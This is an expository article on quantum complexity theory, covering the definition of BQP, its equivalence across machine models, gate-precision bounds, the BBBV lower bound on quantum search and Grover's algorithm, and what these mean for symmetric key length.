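# Quantum complexity theory: which results about unbuilt computers lasted

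## Background: complexity classes, qubits and the black-box model

Quantum complexity theory, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies which problems a computer obeying the laws of quantum mechanics could solve and how many steps it would need. No such computer of any size existed in 1985, when the physicist David Deutsch defined a universal one, or in 1993, when Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani gave the subject its central definition. By 2026 the most advanced machines typically worked with 100 to 200 qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, according to de Wolf's lecture notes *Quantum Computing* (2019, last revised August 2026). The company Quantinuum had also reported a general-purpose computation with error correction running alongside it, according to Ur Rehman's *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation* (2026).

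Computer science began with theorems about a machine nobody had built. Alan Turing described a computing machine in 1936, before electronic computers existed, and the theorems about it still apply to laptops. Quantum theorists had a further advantage, because physicists had worked out the rules of quantum mechanics by the 1920s and had tested them ever since. A theorist could define a quantum computer as any device that follows those rules, then prove theorems about it. Such a proof does not require a working machine, but it can lose its value if an assumption behind it fails or if real machines do not fit the definition.

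### Counting steps

Complexity theorists judge an algorithm by how its number of steps grows with n, the length of the input. A polynomial-time algorithm takes at most some fixed power of n steps, such as n², while the number of steps in an exponential-time algorithm grows like 2ⁿ. At n = 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 1.27 × 10³⁰. A computer that performs a billion steps a second would finish the first calculation in ten microseconds and the second in about 40 trillion years. Even a computer a thousand times faster could only handle inputs about ten bits longer in the same time if the algorithm takes 2ⁿ steps. Theorists therefore use "polynomial" as a rough stand-in for "efficient", although some polynomial-time algorithms, such as one that takes n⁵⁰ steps, are too slow to be useful.

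A "problem" in complexity theory is an infinite family of questions, usually with yes-or-no answers. Aaronson's doctoral thesis, *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World* (2004), which includes a good short guide to the subject, gives the example "Given a graph, is it connected?", where each particular graph is one instance. A complexity class is the set of problems that some kind of machine can solve within a given limit on resources such as time. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time without making random choices. It includes graph connectivity and, as mathematicians proved only in 2002, deciding whether a number is prime.

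BPP contains the problems a classical computer with random bits can solve in polynomial time with a small probability of error, usually defined as at most one third on every input. The exact figure hardly matters, because repeating the computation and taking the majority answer shrinks the error quickly. One example is testing whether two long algebraic expressions are the same polynomial. Multiplying out the brackets can produce exponentially many terms, but if the expressions differ, substituting random numbers will almost always give different values. Most researchers believe that BPP equals P, which would mean that random bits add nothing essential.

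NP contains the problems whose yes-answers have short proofs that a classical computer can check quickly. In the satisfiability problem, the input is a formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and the question is whether some assignment of values makes the formula true. Checking a given assignment is fast, but finding one that works may require trying all 2ⁿ assignments of the n variables.

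A reduction is a fast procedure that turns any instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer, so an efficient algorithm for the second problem also solves the first. Every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability, which is therefore called "NP-complete", and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would show that P equals NP. Nearly everyone expects the two classes to differ, but Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, noted in late November that nobody had proved it since the question arose in 1971. An algebraic relative of the question was settled that month. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes how Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs on the same day that the permanent, a function of a matrix, needs more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. Theorists had regarded that result as a warm-up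 for P versus NP since the late 1970s.

The polynomial hierarchy, PH, extends NP. Satisfiability, an NP problem, is to decide whether there exists an assignment that makes a given formula true. A harder problem is to decide whether there exists a shorter formula that agrees with a given one for all inputs. This adds a "for all" after the "there exists", which puts the problem one level above NP. Each further alternation adds a level, and PH contains all the levels. Researchers believe that PH does not collapse to a finite level, meaning that higher levels keep adding problems. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, and many results in quantum complexity theory depend on it.

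#P, pronounced "sharp P", is the class of counting problems. Its standard example asks how many assignments satisfy a formula. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, since a count above zero already answers the NP question. The computer scientist Seinosuke Toda proved something much stronger: a polynomial-time machine that could obtain such counts on demand could solve every problem in PH.

### Amplitudes and interference

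What follows requires little physics. According to Aaronson's thesis, anyone who can work with vectors of complex numbers can follow almost all research on quantum computing, and positive and negative real numbers are usually enough.

A classical bit is 0 or 1. A qubit has a state of the form α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where the numbers α and β are its amplitudes and |α|² + |β|² = 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|². Measurement destroys the amplitudes and leaves the qubit in the state that was observed. A register of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, one for each string of n bits. For 300 qubits, that is more than the number of particles in the known universe.

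Before the measurement, the computer applies a sequence of gates. Each gate acts on a few qubits and multiplies the vector of amplitudes by a unitary matrix, which is one that keeps the squared magnitudes of the amplitudes adding up to 1. Every unitary matrix has an inverse, so a quantum computer can undo any step except a measurement.

The Hadamard gate, written H, shows what amplitudes can do that probabilities cannot. It acts as follows:

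H|0⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2

H|1⟩ = (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2

Applying the gate once to a qubit in state 0 and then measuring gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. Applying it twice before measuring creates four paths to add up, and each path's amplitude is the product of the amplitudes of its two steps.

| Path | Amplitude under two Hadamard gates | Probability under two coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 → 0 → 0 | +1/2 | 1/4 |
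| 0 → 1 → 0 | +1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0 → 0 → 1 | +1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0 → 1 → 1 | −1/2 | 1/4 |

The amplitudes of the two paths that end at 0 add up to 1, and those of the two that end at 1 cancel. A measurement therefore gives 0 with certainty, although each gate on its own would have randomised the qubit. Physicists call this interference. For ordinary coin tosses, shown in the last column, all the entries are positive and each outcome keeps a probability of one half. *Teaching quantum computing with an interactive textbook*, a 2020 paper on a course for beginners, describes how students meet the Hadamard gate as a "quantum coin toss", try to model it with a probability tree, and find that the tree fails at the second toss. If someone measures the qubit between the gates, only one of the two middle states survives, so nothing cancels and the final result is random again.

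A quantum computer can check all the possible answers in superposition, but it can't then simply read off the right one, as popular accounts often suggest. Applying a Hadamard gate to each of 100 qubits puts the register in a superposition of all 2¹⁰⁰ strings with equal amplitude. A circuit that checks whether a string satisfies a formula can then run once and attach the correct verdict to every string. But a measurement returns only one random string, with its verdict. If a single assignment satisfies the formula, the chance of seeing it is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, which de Wolf points out is no better than picking a string by tossing coins. Aaronson puts the same warning at the top of his blog, as the one thing readers should take from it.

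To do better, an algorithm must make the paths to wrong answers cancel and the paths to right answers reinforce one another. Its designer has to arrange this without knowing which answers are right, which is possible for some problems, but nobody knows how to do it for most.

### Look-ups in a black box

To show that a quantum computer is faster than a classical one, theorists need a fast quantum algorithm and a proof that no fast classical algorithm exists. They have failed to find this kind of proof for P versus NP, so they often work in the query model, where the input is a black box and only the number of look-ups counts. The input can be thought of as a memory of N bits, where the algorithm may look up the bit at any address. A quantum algorithm may look up many addresses in superposition, which counts as one query. Impossibility proofs are feasible in this model because an algorithm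 that has examined too little of the memory cannot tell apart two inputs that require different answers.

An early example comes from Deutsch and the mathematician Richard Jozsa. The memory holds N = 1,024 bits, and either all of them are equal ("constant") or exactly half are 1s ("balanced"). The task is to say which. A classical algorithm that may never err needs 513 look-ups in the worst case, since after 512 zeros the other half could still be all ones. A quantum algorithm needs one:

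1. It starts with ten qubits at 0, enough to hold one address, and applies a Hadamard gate to each. All 1,024 addresses now have the same amplitude.
2. It makes one query, which reverses the sign of the amplitude at every address that holds a 1.
3. It applies the ten Hadamard gates again and measures.

The amplitude of the all-zeros result equals the average of the 1,024 signs. For a constant memory, that average is +1 or −1, so the measurement always gives all zeros. For a balanced memory, the signs cancel, so the measurement never gives all zeros. This is the two-gate calculation from the table on a larger scale.

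The gap between quantum and classical algorithms is much smaller if the classical algorithm can use random bits. It can then look up 11 random addresses and answer "constant" if all 11 bits are equal. On a balanced memory, it errs about once in a thousand tries. The quantum algorithm's one lookup now compares with 11 classical lookups instead of 513, and 11 are still enough for larger memories. Later researchers had to find problems where random bits did not close the gap.

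The guarantee that the memory is either constant or balanced is a promise. *Quantum Computational Complexity* (Watrous, 2008) defines a promise problem as two separate sets of inputs, one requiring the answer yes and the other no. An algorithm may do anything on an input outside both sets. The procedure above would nearly always report "constant" for a memory with three 1s and 1,021 0s, and this would not count as a mistake.

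Theorists also attach black boxes, called oracles, to whole complexity classes. An oracle returns the value of some function in a single step, however hard the function is to compute. An oracle separation is a proof that two classes differ when all machines are given the same oracle. In the 1970s Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay constructed one oracle that makes P and NP differ and another that makes them equal. Any argument that works with every oracle therefore cannot settle P versus NP, which rules out many standard techniques.

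Results about black boxes can apply to ordinary problems through reductions. Factoring 15 is a small example. The powers of 2, divided by 15, leave remainders 2, 4, 8, 1, and then the same four again, so the sequence has period 4. Therefore 15 divides 2⁴ − 1, which equals (2² − 1)(2² + 1), or 3 × 5. The same method works for large numbers, with some care over the choice of base. Factoring thus reduces to finding a period, which can also be posed as a black-box problem if the box's contents are promised to repeat. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a fast quantum algorithm for finding the period. Factoring with it requires no hypothetical box, because a computer can calculate the remainders itself.

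### Three grades of result

An unconditional theorem depends on nothing beyond the definitions. Bernstein and Vazirani proved unconditionally that a classical computer can reproduce any polynomial-time quantum computation with polynomial memory, though it may take exponential time. Suppose someone also proved a quantum speedup unconditionally outside the query model, by showing that some problem is easy for quantum computers but outside BPP. By Bernstein and Vazirani's theorem, a classical computer could solve that problem with polynomial memory but not in polynomial time. De Wolf notes that this would settle a question open since the 1960s, and concludes that such a proof, if it exists, will probably be very hard to find.

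An oracle result is weaker evidence about actual computers. The number of look-ups is proven, so no later discovery can change it. It is still unknown whether the gap survives when a real formula or program replaces the black box, because an algorithm could exploit the inner workings of either.

A conditional result is a theorem whose conclusion holds only if a stated, unproved conjecture is true. A famous example, based on Shor's algorithm, is that if classical computers cannot factor large numbers in polynomial time, a working quantum computer could do something that no classical computer can do efficiently. Aaronson argued that at least one of three wild-sounding claims must be true: quantum mechanics needs revision, factoring has a fast classical algorithm, or the extended Church–Turing thesis is false. That thesis says that a classical computer with random bits can efficiently simulate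 any physically realisable computer. Aaronson's argument is sound whichever claim is true. But if someone found a fast classical way to factor, Shor's algorithm would still be correct and would no longer be evidence that quantum computers are faster.

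## The definition of BQP, 1985 to 1993

BQP is the class of problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. This definition, central to the field, dates from 1993 and grew out of an older question about what a physical machine can compute given unlimited time.

### Deutsch's universal computer

Turing proposed in 1936 that his machine could compute every function that people would naturally call computable. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, Deutsch (1985) turned this into a claim about physics, that a single universal machine, working by finite means, can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. Turing's machine cannot do this in a classical world, because a classical system has a continuum of possible states and a Turing machine has only countably many inputs. Deutsch argued that a quantum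 machine could perfectly simulate every finite physical system.

Deutsch's machine has a finite processor and an unlimited tape of qubits. At each step, one fixed unitary rule acts on the processor and a single cell of the tape, and the machine moves one cell left or right. The universal version has all the instructions of an ordinary Turing machine, plus a few operations that rotate a single qubit or shift its phase by a fixed angle. Deutsch chose an irrational multiple of π for this angle, so repeated rotations never return exactly to the start and eventually come as close as one likes to every possible angle. Deutsch showed, by induction on the number of qubits, that programs for this machine can approximate any unitary operation on any number of qubits.

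The universal quantum computer computes exactly the same functions as a Turing machine, so any advantage in computing functions had to be in speed. Deutsch wrote that complexity theory for the new machine "deserves further investigation", but concluded that quantum programs could not compute any function faster on average. A program can evaluate a function f on N inputs in superposition in the time one evaluation takes. But an attempt to extract a joint property of all N values succeeds with probability at most 1/N, so it takes at least N attempts on average. Deutsch's example was an investment strategy that depends on two day-long calculations. A classical computer would always finish a day late, while the quantum computer would deliver the strategy on time on half of all days and nothing on the others.

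That conclusion did not last, because the calculation is correct only for programs that write each value f(i) into a blank slot beside i. The procedure for constant and balanced memories, described above, puts the values into the signs of the amplitudes instead. Deutsch's machine could have done the same by starting the slot in the state (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. For N = 2, one evaluation is then enough to determine with certainty whether f(0) and f(1) are equal, which Deutsch's program managed only half the time.

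### An efficient universal machine

Deutsch's universal computer could simulate any other quantum computer, but it might need exponentially many steps to do so. This made it unsuitable for a theory of efficient computation, though not for Deutsch's purpose, because a problem might be easy on one quantum computer and hard on the universal one. In *Quantum Complexity Theory* (1997), the journal version of their 1993 conference paper, Bernstein and Vazirani described a universal machine without this problem. It takes a description of any quantum Turing machine, an input, a number of steps T and an accuracy ε, and produces a state within distance ε of the one that machine would reach after T steps. The time it needs is polynomial in T, 1/ε and the length of the input.

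Most of Bernstein and Vazirani's work went into timing, because two computational paths can cancel only if they reach the same configuration at the same moment. Even a simple loop can prevent this if it runs ten times on one path and twelve on another. They showed how to rewrite classical routines as reversible ones whose running time depends only on the length of the input. Their final machine is an ordinary deterministic computer with one quantum operation, a rotation of a single qubit. Two other groups found that amplitudes of 3/5 and 4/5 are enough for that rotation.

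An efficient universal machine made a short definition possible. A problem is in BQP if a polynomial-time quantum Turing machine answers it correctly with probability at least 2/3 on every input. Bernstein and Vazirani also defined EQP, an exact version in which the machine must always be right.

*One Complexity Theorist's View of Quantum Computing* (Fortnow, 2000) restated the definition of BQP without any physics. A computation with random bits repeatedly multiplies a list of probabilities by a matrix that keeps their sum equal to 1. The definition of BQP instead allows negative entries, requires the matrix to preserve the sum of the squares, and squares the final entry to obtain a probability. Someone who knew nothing of quantum mechanics could study this class.

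### From machines to circuits

Quantum programmers now think in circuits, which are sequences of gates on a fixed set of qubits. Yao proved in *Quantum Circuit Complexity* (1993) that polynomial-size circuits can do everything that polynomial-time quantum Turing machines can.

In t steps, the machine's head can reach at most 2t + 1 cells of the tape. Yao's circuit represents each cell with a few qubits, which hold the cell's symbol and a marker for the head. One step of the machine affects only the head's cell and its neighbours, so a small gate acting on three adjacent cells can carry it out. Since the head may be in a superposition of many positions, the circuit applies this gate all along the tape. If the head has just moved right, however, the next gate could move it again. Yao therefore gave the head a different marker once it had moved, designed the gate to leave a head with that marker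 unchanged, and reset the markers after each sweep. He also had to prove that a unitary gate with these properties exists. The circuit uses about 2t² copies of the gate, or two million for a thousand steps.

The result also answered a question Bernstein and Vazirani had left open. Their universal machine could simulate only machines whose head moves at every step, and they could not rule out that letting the head stay still would add power. Yao's simulation covers both kinds of machine.

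The equivalence still needed a restriction on how the circuits are chosen. A circuit takes inputs of only one length, so an algorithm is an infinite family of circuits, and a designer with complete freedom could build the answers to uncomputable problems into the family. To prevent this, a classical computer must be able to write out the circuit for inputs of length n in time polynomial in n. Nishimura and Ozawa write in *Perfect Computational Equivalence between Quantum Turing Machines and Finitely Generated Uniform Quantum Circuit Families* that researchers often treated Yao's theorem as a full equivalence by analogy with classical circuits. Nishimura and Ozawa worked out the requirement rigorously and confirmed that both models give the same BQP. Yao's paper was an extended abstract that left out many details. Molina and Watrous supplied some of them in *Revisiting the simulation of quantum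 Turing machines by quantum circuits* (2018).

### How precise the gates must be

Amplitudes can have infinitely many digits. If a quantum computer needed all of them, it would be an analog device, and theorists already knew that hypothetical computers with infinite precision can perform computations that no realistic machine could.

Bernstein and Vazirani showed that small gate errors add rather than compound. Suppose each gate leaves the state at most a distance ε from where the perfect gate would have put it. After one gate, the state is off by at most ε. The next gate is unitary, so it preserves the distance between the actual state and the intended one, and its own error adds at most another ε. After T gates, the total error is at most Tε.

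For a million gates and a total error of 0.01, each gate may be off by 0.01/1,000,000, or 10⁻⁸. Since log₂(10⁸) is about 26.6, specifying a number this accurately takes 27 bits, and a few more cover the fact that a gate has several entries. The requirement grows very slowly with the length of the computation:

| Number of gates | Allowed error per gate | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 10⁻⁵ | 17 |
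| One million | 10⁻⁸ | 27 |
| One billion | 10⁻¹¹ | 37 |
| One trillion | 10⁻¹⁴ | 47 |

Another of their lemmas shows that if two states are 0.01 apart, the probability of any outcome differs between them by at most 0.04. An algorithm that is right with probability 2/3 is therefore still right with probability above 0.62 after an error of that size, and repeating it and taking the majority answer can raise that probability again.

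In an early version of the paper, the number of bits needed to specify each amplitude grew as a power of the number of steps, T, rather than as its logarithm. The computer scientist Richard Lipton objected that such a machine would not be digital. An amplitude corresponds to a physical quantity, such as the angle of a polariser, and k bits fix that angle to one part in 2ᵏ. If a million steps required a million bits, an engineer would have to set the angle to about one part in 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰. Bernstein and Vazirani proved the logarithmic bound shortly afterwards.

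The bound sets a target for hardware but doesn't show that anyone can meet it. If each gate has a fixed error of one part in a thousand, the bound guarantees nothing after a thousand gates. In 1997 Bernstein and Vazirani acknowledged that several authors saw fundamental obstacles of this sort, and replied by citing the first quantum error-correcting codes, which were then very recent.

The definition must also restrict the amplitudes. A gate could rotate a qubit by an angle whose binary digits record, for each computer program in turn, whether that program ever halts. Turing proved that no algorithm can produce this list, but a machine with this gate could use it many times to estimate the angle and read off the answers. Fortnow, reporting a result of Leonard Adleman, Jonathan DeMarrais and Ming-Deh Huang, notes that with arbitrary real amplitudes BQP would contain "arbitrarily complicated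 languages", meaning problems of any difficulty. This is consistent with the precision theorem, because a computation of T steps still depends on only about log T digits of the angle. The builder would have no algorithm for computing those digits.

Bernstein and Vazirani therefore allowed only amplitudes that a classical computer can calculate to n bits in time polynomial in n. Fortnow regards the unrestricted version as cheating and points out that the same trick works for classical computers with a suitably biased coin.

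### Gate sets, repetition and subroutines

Hardware builders can't choose their gates freely, so a useful definition should not depend on which ones they have. Repeating a single rotation, as in Deutsch's construction, approximates any other rotation, but reaching an accuracy of 10⁻⁸ can take hundreds of millions of repetitions. The Solovay–Kitaev theorem gives a much better bound. As Watrous states it, a circuit made from a standard set of gates can approximate any operation on a fixed number of qubits to accuracy ε, with a size at most some fixed power of log(1/ε). For the million-gate computation, log₂(1/ε) is about 27, so changing the gate set multiplies the computation's length by a power of 27 instead of a power of a hundred million.

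The exact value 2/3 in the definition is unimportant, as it is for BPP, because a majority vote over five hundred repetitions reduces an error of 1/3 to below one in a trillion. Watrous notes that the gap between the probabilities of "yes" on yes-inputs and on no-inputs can even shrink as the input length n grows, provided it stays above 1/p(n) for some polynomial p.

Subroutines required more thought because scratch work left in memory, which is harmless in a classical program, can destroy the interference in a quantum one. If a subroutine runs between the two Hadamard gates of the earlier example and leaves behind a copy of the qubit's value, the two paths to 1 end in different overall states and no longer cancel, just as if someone had measured the qubit between the gates.

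Charles Bennett, Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Vazirani found the remedy. The program runs the subroutine, using repetition to make its error tiny, and copies the answer onto a fresh qubit. It then runs the subroutine backwards, which erases the scratch work but keeps the copied answer. A BQP algorithm can therefore call other BQP algorithms any number of times within polynomial time, and the result is still in BQP. Nishimura and Ozawa's *Quantum subroutine problem and the robustness of quantum complexity classes* extended this to programs in which some paths in a superposition call the subroutine and others do not.

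### Adding up the paths

Bernstein and Vazirani placed BQP between two classical classes. It contains BPP, because a quantum computer can run classical routines in reversible form and toss coins by measuring qubits. In the other direction, a classical computer could solve every problem in BQP if it had an oracle for #P, the class of counting problems. The proof adds up the amplitudes of computational paths, and is short if one uses a convenient gate set:

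1. Take a circuit that solves the problem and rewrite it with Hadamard and Toffoli gates only. A Toffoli gate flips one bit if two others are both 1, so it sends each string of bits to exactly one other string. An extra qubit makes it possible to do without complex numbers.
2. Run this circuit, copy its answer onto a fresh qubit, and run the circuit backwards. Consider the final string in which the answer qubit is 1 and all other qubits have their starting values. Its amplitude equals p, the probability that the original circuit answers yes.
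3. Every Hadamard gate splits each path in two. If the original circuit has h Hadamard gates, the doubled circuit has 2h, so each path has amplitude +1/2ʰ or −1/2ʰ. Let A be the number of positive paths that end at the chosen string and B the number of negative ones. Then p = (A − B)/2ʰ.
4. Given the branch taken at each Hadamard gate, a classical computer can follow one path in polynomial time and check its sign and its end point. A and B are therefore #P counts. Ask the oracle for both, calculate p, and answer yes if p is above 1/2.

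A circuit that applies one Hadamard gate to a qubit in state 0 and reports the result provides a check. In the doubled circuit, only one path ends at the chosen string, and it is positive, so A = 1, B = 0 and p = 1/2, as expected. Bernstein and Vazirani's own proof, which followed a suggestion by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, allows general complex amplitudes. It uses four counts, for the positive and negative contributions to the real and imaginary parts.

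The oracle is essential because if the original circuit has 100 Hadamard gates, the doubled one has 2²⁰⁰ paths, far too many to list. A computer without the oracle could still go through them one at a time with little memory, which is how Bernstein and Vazirani proved the polynomial-memory bound mentioned earlier.

The containment is one reason an unconditional proof of a quantum speedup is so hard to find. Since a #P oracle is enough to solve everything in BQP, such a proof would also show that some counting problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. Nearly everyone believes this, but proving it would be what Bernstein and Vazirani call "a major breakthrough in complexity theory". The November 2026 proof about the permanent does not prove it. Computing the permanent is as hard as any problem in #P, but that proof covers only methods built from additions and multiplications, and an ordinary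 program can also manipulate individual digits. Without an unconditional proof, Bernstein and Vazirani offered an oracle separation as evidence for a quantum advantage.

### Later designs for hardware

Physicists later proposed quantum computers that look nothing like a Turing machine or a circuit, and any of them might have turned out to solve a different class of problems.

In 2001 Robert Raussendorf and Hans Briegel described measurement-based computing. The operator prepares one large entangled state, in which the qubits are correlated in ways no classical system can match, and then only measures qubits one by one, choosing each measurement based on earlier results. A few measurements can implement one gate, so the method can simulate any circuit with modest overhead. A circuit can also prepare the state and carry out the measurements.

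A topological computer would store information in anyons, particle-like disturbances in certain two-dimensional materials, and compute by moving them around one another. In 2002, Michael Freedman, Kitaev and Zhenghan Wang showed that quantum circuits can simulate such a machine efficiently. In a companion paper that year, Freedman, Michael Larsen and Wang showed that some types of anyons can simulate quantum circuits.

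Adiabatic computing starts with a system in its lowest-energy state and slowly changes the forces on it until the new lowest-energy state encodes the answer. Quantum circuits can simulate this by dividing the change into small steps. Showing that adiabatic computing can efficiently simulate circuits was harder, because the system might have to change so slowly that the advantage disappears. Dorit Aharonov and five colleagues proved in 2004 that polynomial time is enough, by encoding the whole history of a circuit's computation in a lowest-energy state that the system can reach in that time. Their proof uses more general forces than those in early commercial annealing machines, for which no such equivalence is known.

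All these models define the same BQP, assuming the hardware has no uncorrected errors. The equivalences allow any polynomial overhead, so they do not show which design would be fastest in practice.

### What theorists abandoned

The quantum Turing machine soon fell out of use. Molina and Watrous call it "rather cumbersome" and date the switch to circuits to the mid- to late 1990s. In a circuit, applying a Hadamard gate to each of n qubits takes a column of n gates. For the same task, Bernstein and Vazirani had to design a machine with five internal states that scans the tape in both directions and halts after 2n + 4 steps. Halting was also awkward, because a reversible machine cannot signal that it has finished by ceasing to change. Deutsch therefore reserved one qubit as a flag for the user to check from time to time, while Bernstein and Vazirani required all paths to finish at the same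 step. In 2008, Watrous's survey defined BQP entirely through circuits.

EQP, the exact class, has fared worse, because the argument that makes gate sets interchangeable relies on approximation. Replacing a gate with a close substitute might change a probability of 1 to 0.999999, which is allowed in BQP but not in EQP. Nishimura and Ozawa give the example of a universal gate set whose rotations use an angle with cosine 4/5. Circuits made from these gates can solve every problem in BQP if they may err, but if they must never err, they can solve only the problems in P, which a classical computer can solve without random bits.

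Bernstein and Vazirani's definition eases the problem by letting each machine have its own finite set of amplitudes. Nishimura and Ozawa proved that EQP, defined this way, matches circuit families that each use a finite gate set. But the Fourier transform, which finds the period in Shor's algorithm, is normally written with rotations that get finer as the input grows, so no finite set contains them all. *On computation with 'probabilities' modulo k* (2014) describes the finite-gate rule as an artificial line between quantum algorithms and "meta-algorithms", which specify new gates for each input length. It proposes a broader exact class that includes both.

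The difficulty remains when certainty is required on only one side. *QMA has perfect completeness* (Grewal and Rudolph, 2026), a paper mainly about quantum proofs, discusses the version of BQP in which the computer must accept every yes-input with certainty but may sometimes err on the others. As of September 2026, nobody knew whether this class equals BQP, or whether any single finite gate set is enough to define it.

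## The limit on quantum search

After Shor found a fast quantum algorithm for factoring in 1994, the obvious next question was whether quantum computers could also solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. Shor wrote in *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer* that quantum computers would probably not become widely useful unless they could, because most important problems had turned out to be either NP-complete or easy for classical computers.

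*Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* (Bennett, Bernstein, Brassard and Vazirani, 1996) proved that if exactly one of N items in a black box is marked, any quantum algorithm needs on the order of √N queries to find it. A classical computer needs about N/2 queries on average, so this result, known as the BBBV bound, allows at most a quadratic speedup. That rules out black-box search as a fast way to find the assignment that satisfies a large formula. A formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments, so the search would take about 2⁵⁰ queries, or 10¹⁵. With 200 variables it would take about 10³⁰.

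The bound is more than a year older than Lov Grover's matching algorithm, although the published paper, dated December 1996, cites the algorithm. Shor, in a version from January 1996, cites the bound as a 1994 preprint and describes it as one of "some weak indications" that quantum computers cannot solve NP-complete problems. Aaronson also dates the proof to 1994. When Grover presented the algorithm in *A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search* (1996), he could already state that no quantum algorithm would be faster by more than a constant factor.

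### The hybrid argument

The proof compares two runs of the same algorithm. In the first, every memory address holds a 0, and in the second, a single address holds a 1. The algorithm must answer "nothing there" in the first case and "found" in the second, so its final states must be clearly different. The steps below follow Zalka's version in *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal*.

1. Run the algorithm on the empty memory. Just before each query, record the weight on every address, which is the sum of the squared amplitudes of all branches about to look it up. The weights at one query add up to at most 1, so over T queries they add up to at most T.
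2. Since there are N addresses, at least one of them receives a total weight of at most T/N. Call it y.
3. Put a 1 at y and run the algorithm again. At each query, the change affects only the part of the state that is looking up y. If that part has weight w, its amplitude has size √w. At worst, the new answer reverses its sign, which moves the state by 2√w.
4. Every later operation is unitary and preserves distances, so the shifts from different queries can add up but cannot grow.
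5. The T weights on y total at most T/N. The sum of their square roots is largest when they are all equal, at 1/N each. The final state therefore moves by at most T × 2/√N, or 2T/√N.

If the algorithm errs at most one third of the time, its probability of answering "found" must differ between the runs by at least 1/3. Bernstein and Vazirani's lemma on nearby states then implies that the final states are at least 1/12 apart. So T, the number of queries, is at least √N/24, or 43 for 1,048,576 items. In *Tight bounds on quantum searching* (1996), Boyer, Brassard and colleagues refined the argument and raised this to 391 queries for an even chance of finding the item.

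The algorithm can't avoid this limit by putting more weight on y, because the first run fixes all the weights before y is chosen. Measuring partway through doesn't help either, since a quantum computer can postpone every measurement to the end without making extra queries. The argument is called "hybrid" because it compares the two runs using mixed runs, in which some queries go to the empty memory and the rest to the altered one.

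The proof also shows why the speedup is quadratic. After T random look-ups, a classical algorithm has found the item with probability T/N. In a quantum algorithm, each look-up can add about 1/√N to the item's amplitude, so after T look-ups the amplitude can reach about T/√N, and the probability, which is its square, about T²/N. Later researchers proved the same √N limit by treating an algorithm's probability of answering yes as a polynomial in the bits of the memory.

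### Grover's algorithm as a rotation

Grover's algorithm starts with equal amplitudes on all N addresses and repeats two operations. A query reverses the sign of the marked item's amplitude, and then a fixed sequence of gates reflects every amplitude about the average amplitude.

With four items, every amplitude starts at 1/2. If the third item is marked, the query changes the amplitudes to 1/2, 1/2, −1/2 and 1/2, whose average is 1/4. Reflecting about 1/4 turns each 1/2 into 0 and −1/2 into 1. A measurement then gives the third item with certainty after one query, while a classical search may need three.

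For larger lists, the state can be pictured as an arrow in a plane. The horizontal axis represents an equal mixture of the unmarked items, and the vertical axis represents the marked one. The arrow starts at a small angle θ above the horizontal, where sin θ = 1/√N. The query reflects the arrow in the horizontal axis, and the second operation reflects it in the line along which it started. Together, the two reflections rotate the arrow by 2θ, so after j rounds it is at an angle of (2j + 1)θ and the chance of success is sin²((2j + 1)θ). With four items, θ is 30° and one rotation of 60° makes the arrow vertical. With 1,048,576 items, each rotation is only about 0.11°, and reaching the vertical takes 804 rounds.

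| Queries | Chance of success with Grover's algorithm | Chance of success with classical look-ups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 117,000 | 1 in 1,050,000 |
| 100 | 3.8% | 0.01% |
| 402 | 50% | 0.04% |
| 804 | over 99.9999% | 0.08% |
| 1,608 | below 1 in a billion | 0.15% |

As the last row shows, the arrow swings past the vertical if the algorithm runs too long. The right stopping point also depends on how many items are marked. Boyer and colleagues calculated that if four of the 1,048,576 items were marked, 804 rounds would find one of them less than once in a million tries. When the number of marked items is unknown, they pick the number of rounds at random from a small range, check the result, and widen the range after each failure. This still takes on the order of √(N/t) rounds on average for t marked items. They also found that stopping early reduces the average number of rounds. With one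 marked item, measuring after 596 rounds succeeds 84% of the time, and restarting after each failure takes an average of 706 rounds instead of 804.

Grover's algorithm uses 402 queries for a 50% chance of success, within 3% of the 391 that Boyer and colleagues proved necessary. The hybrid argument allows the shifts from successive queries to line up in a straight line, but in Grover's algorithm they follow an arc. Zalka closed the remaining gap by accounting for this curve, proving that no algorithm with the same number of queries has a higher chance of success than Grover's, up to the point where Grover's arrow is vertical.

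### How long a secret key should be

A symmetric cipher, such as the widely used standard AES, encrypts and decrypts with the same secret key. An attacker who has one message in both plain and encrypted form can test a key by encrypting the plain message and comparing the result with the encrypted one. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, so Grover's algorithm would need about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ rounds (roughly 2⁶⁴), each of which includes running the cipher. At a billion rounds per second, that takes 459 years.

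These rounds have to happen one after another. A thousand classical computers can divide a search among themselves and finish it a thousand times sooner. If k quantum computers each search one kth of the keys, each needs √(N/k) rounds, so the search is only √k times faster. Zalka proved that no other arrangement does substantially better, even if the machines share entangled states. If the machines query k black boxes at once, T rounds spread a total weight of kT over the addresses instead of T, and the rest of the hybrid argument is unchanged. A million quantum computers would cut the 459 years to about 168 days, but together they would do a thousand times as much work as one machine searching alone. *Asymptotic bounds on quantum partial search algorithm* (2026) presents a parallel scheme that improves on an established one, but only in a lower-order term.

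NIST, the US standards agency, took this limit into account in 2016, when it invited cryptographers to submit algorithms that could withstand quantum computers. It defined the lowest acceptable level of security as the difficulty of finding a 128-bit AES key, and estimated that the quantum computers envisaged at the time might perform about 2⁴⁰ gates in sequence in a year. Even if each round of Grover's algorithm took only one gate, finding a 128-bit key within that year would require more than 100 trillion machines.

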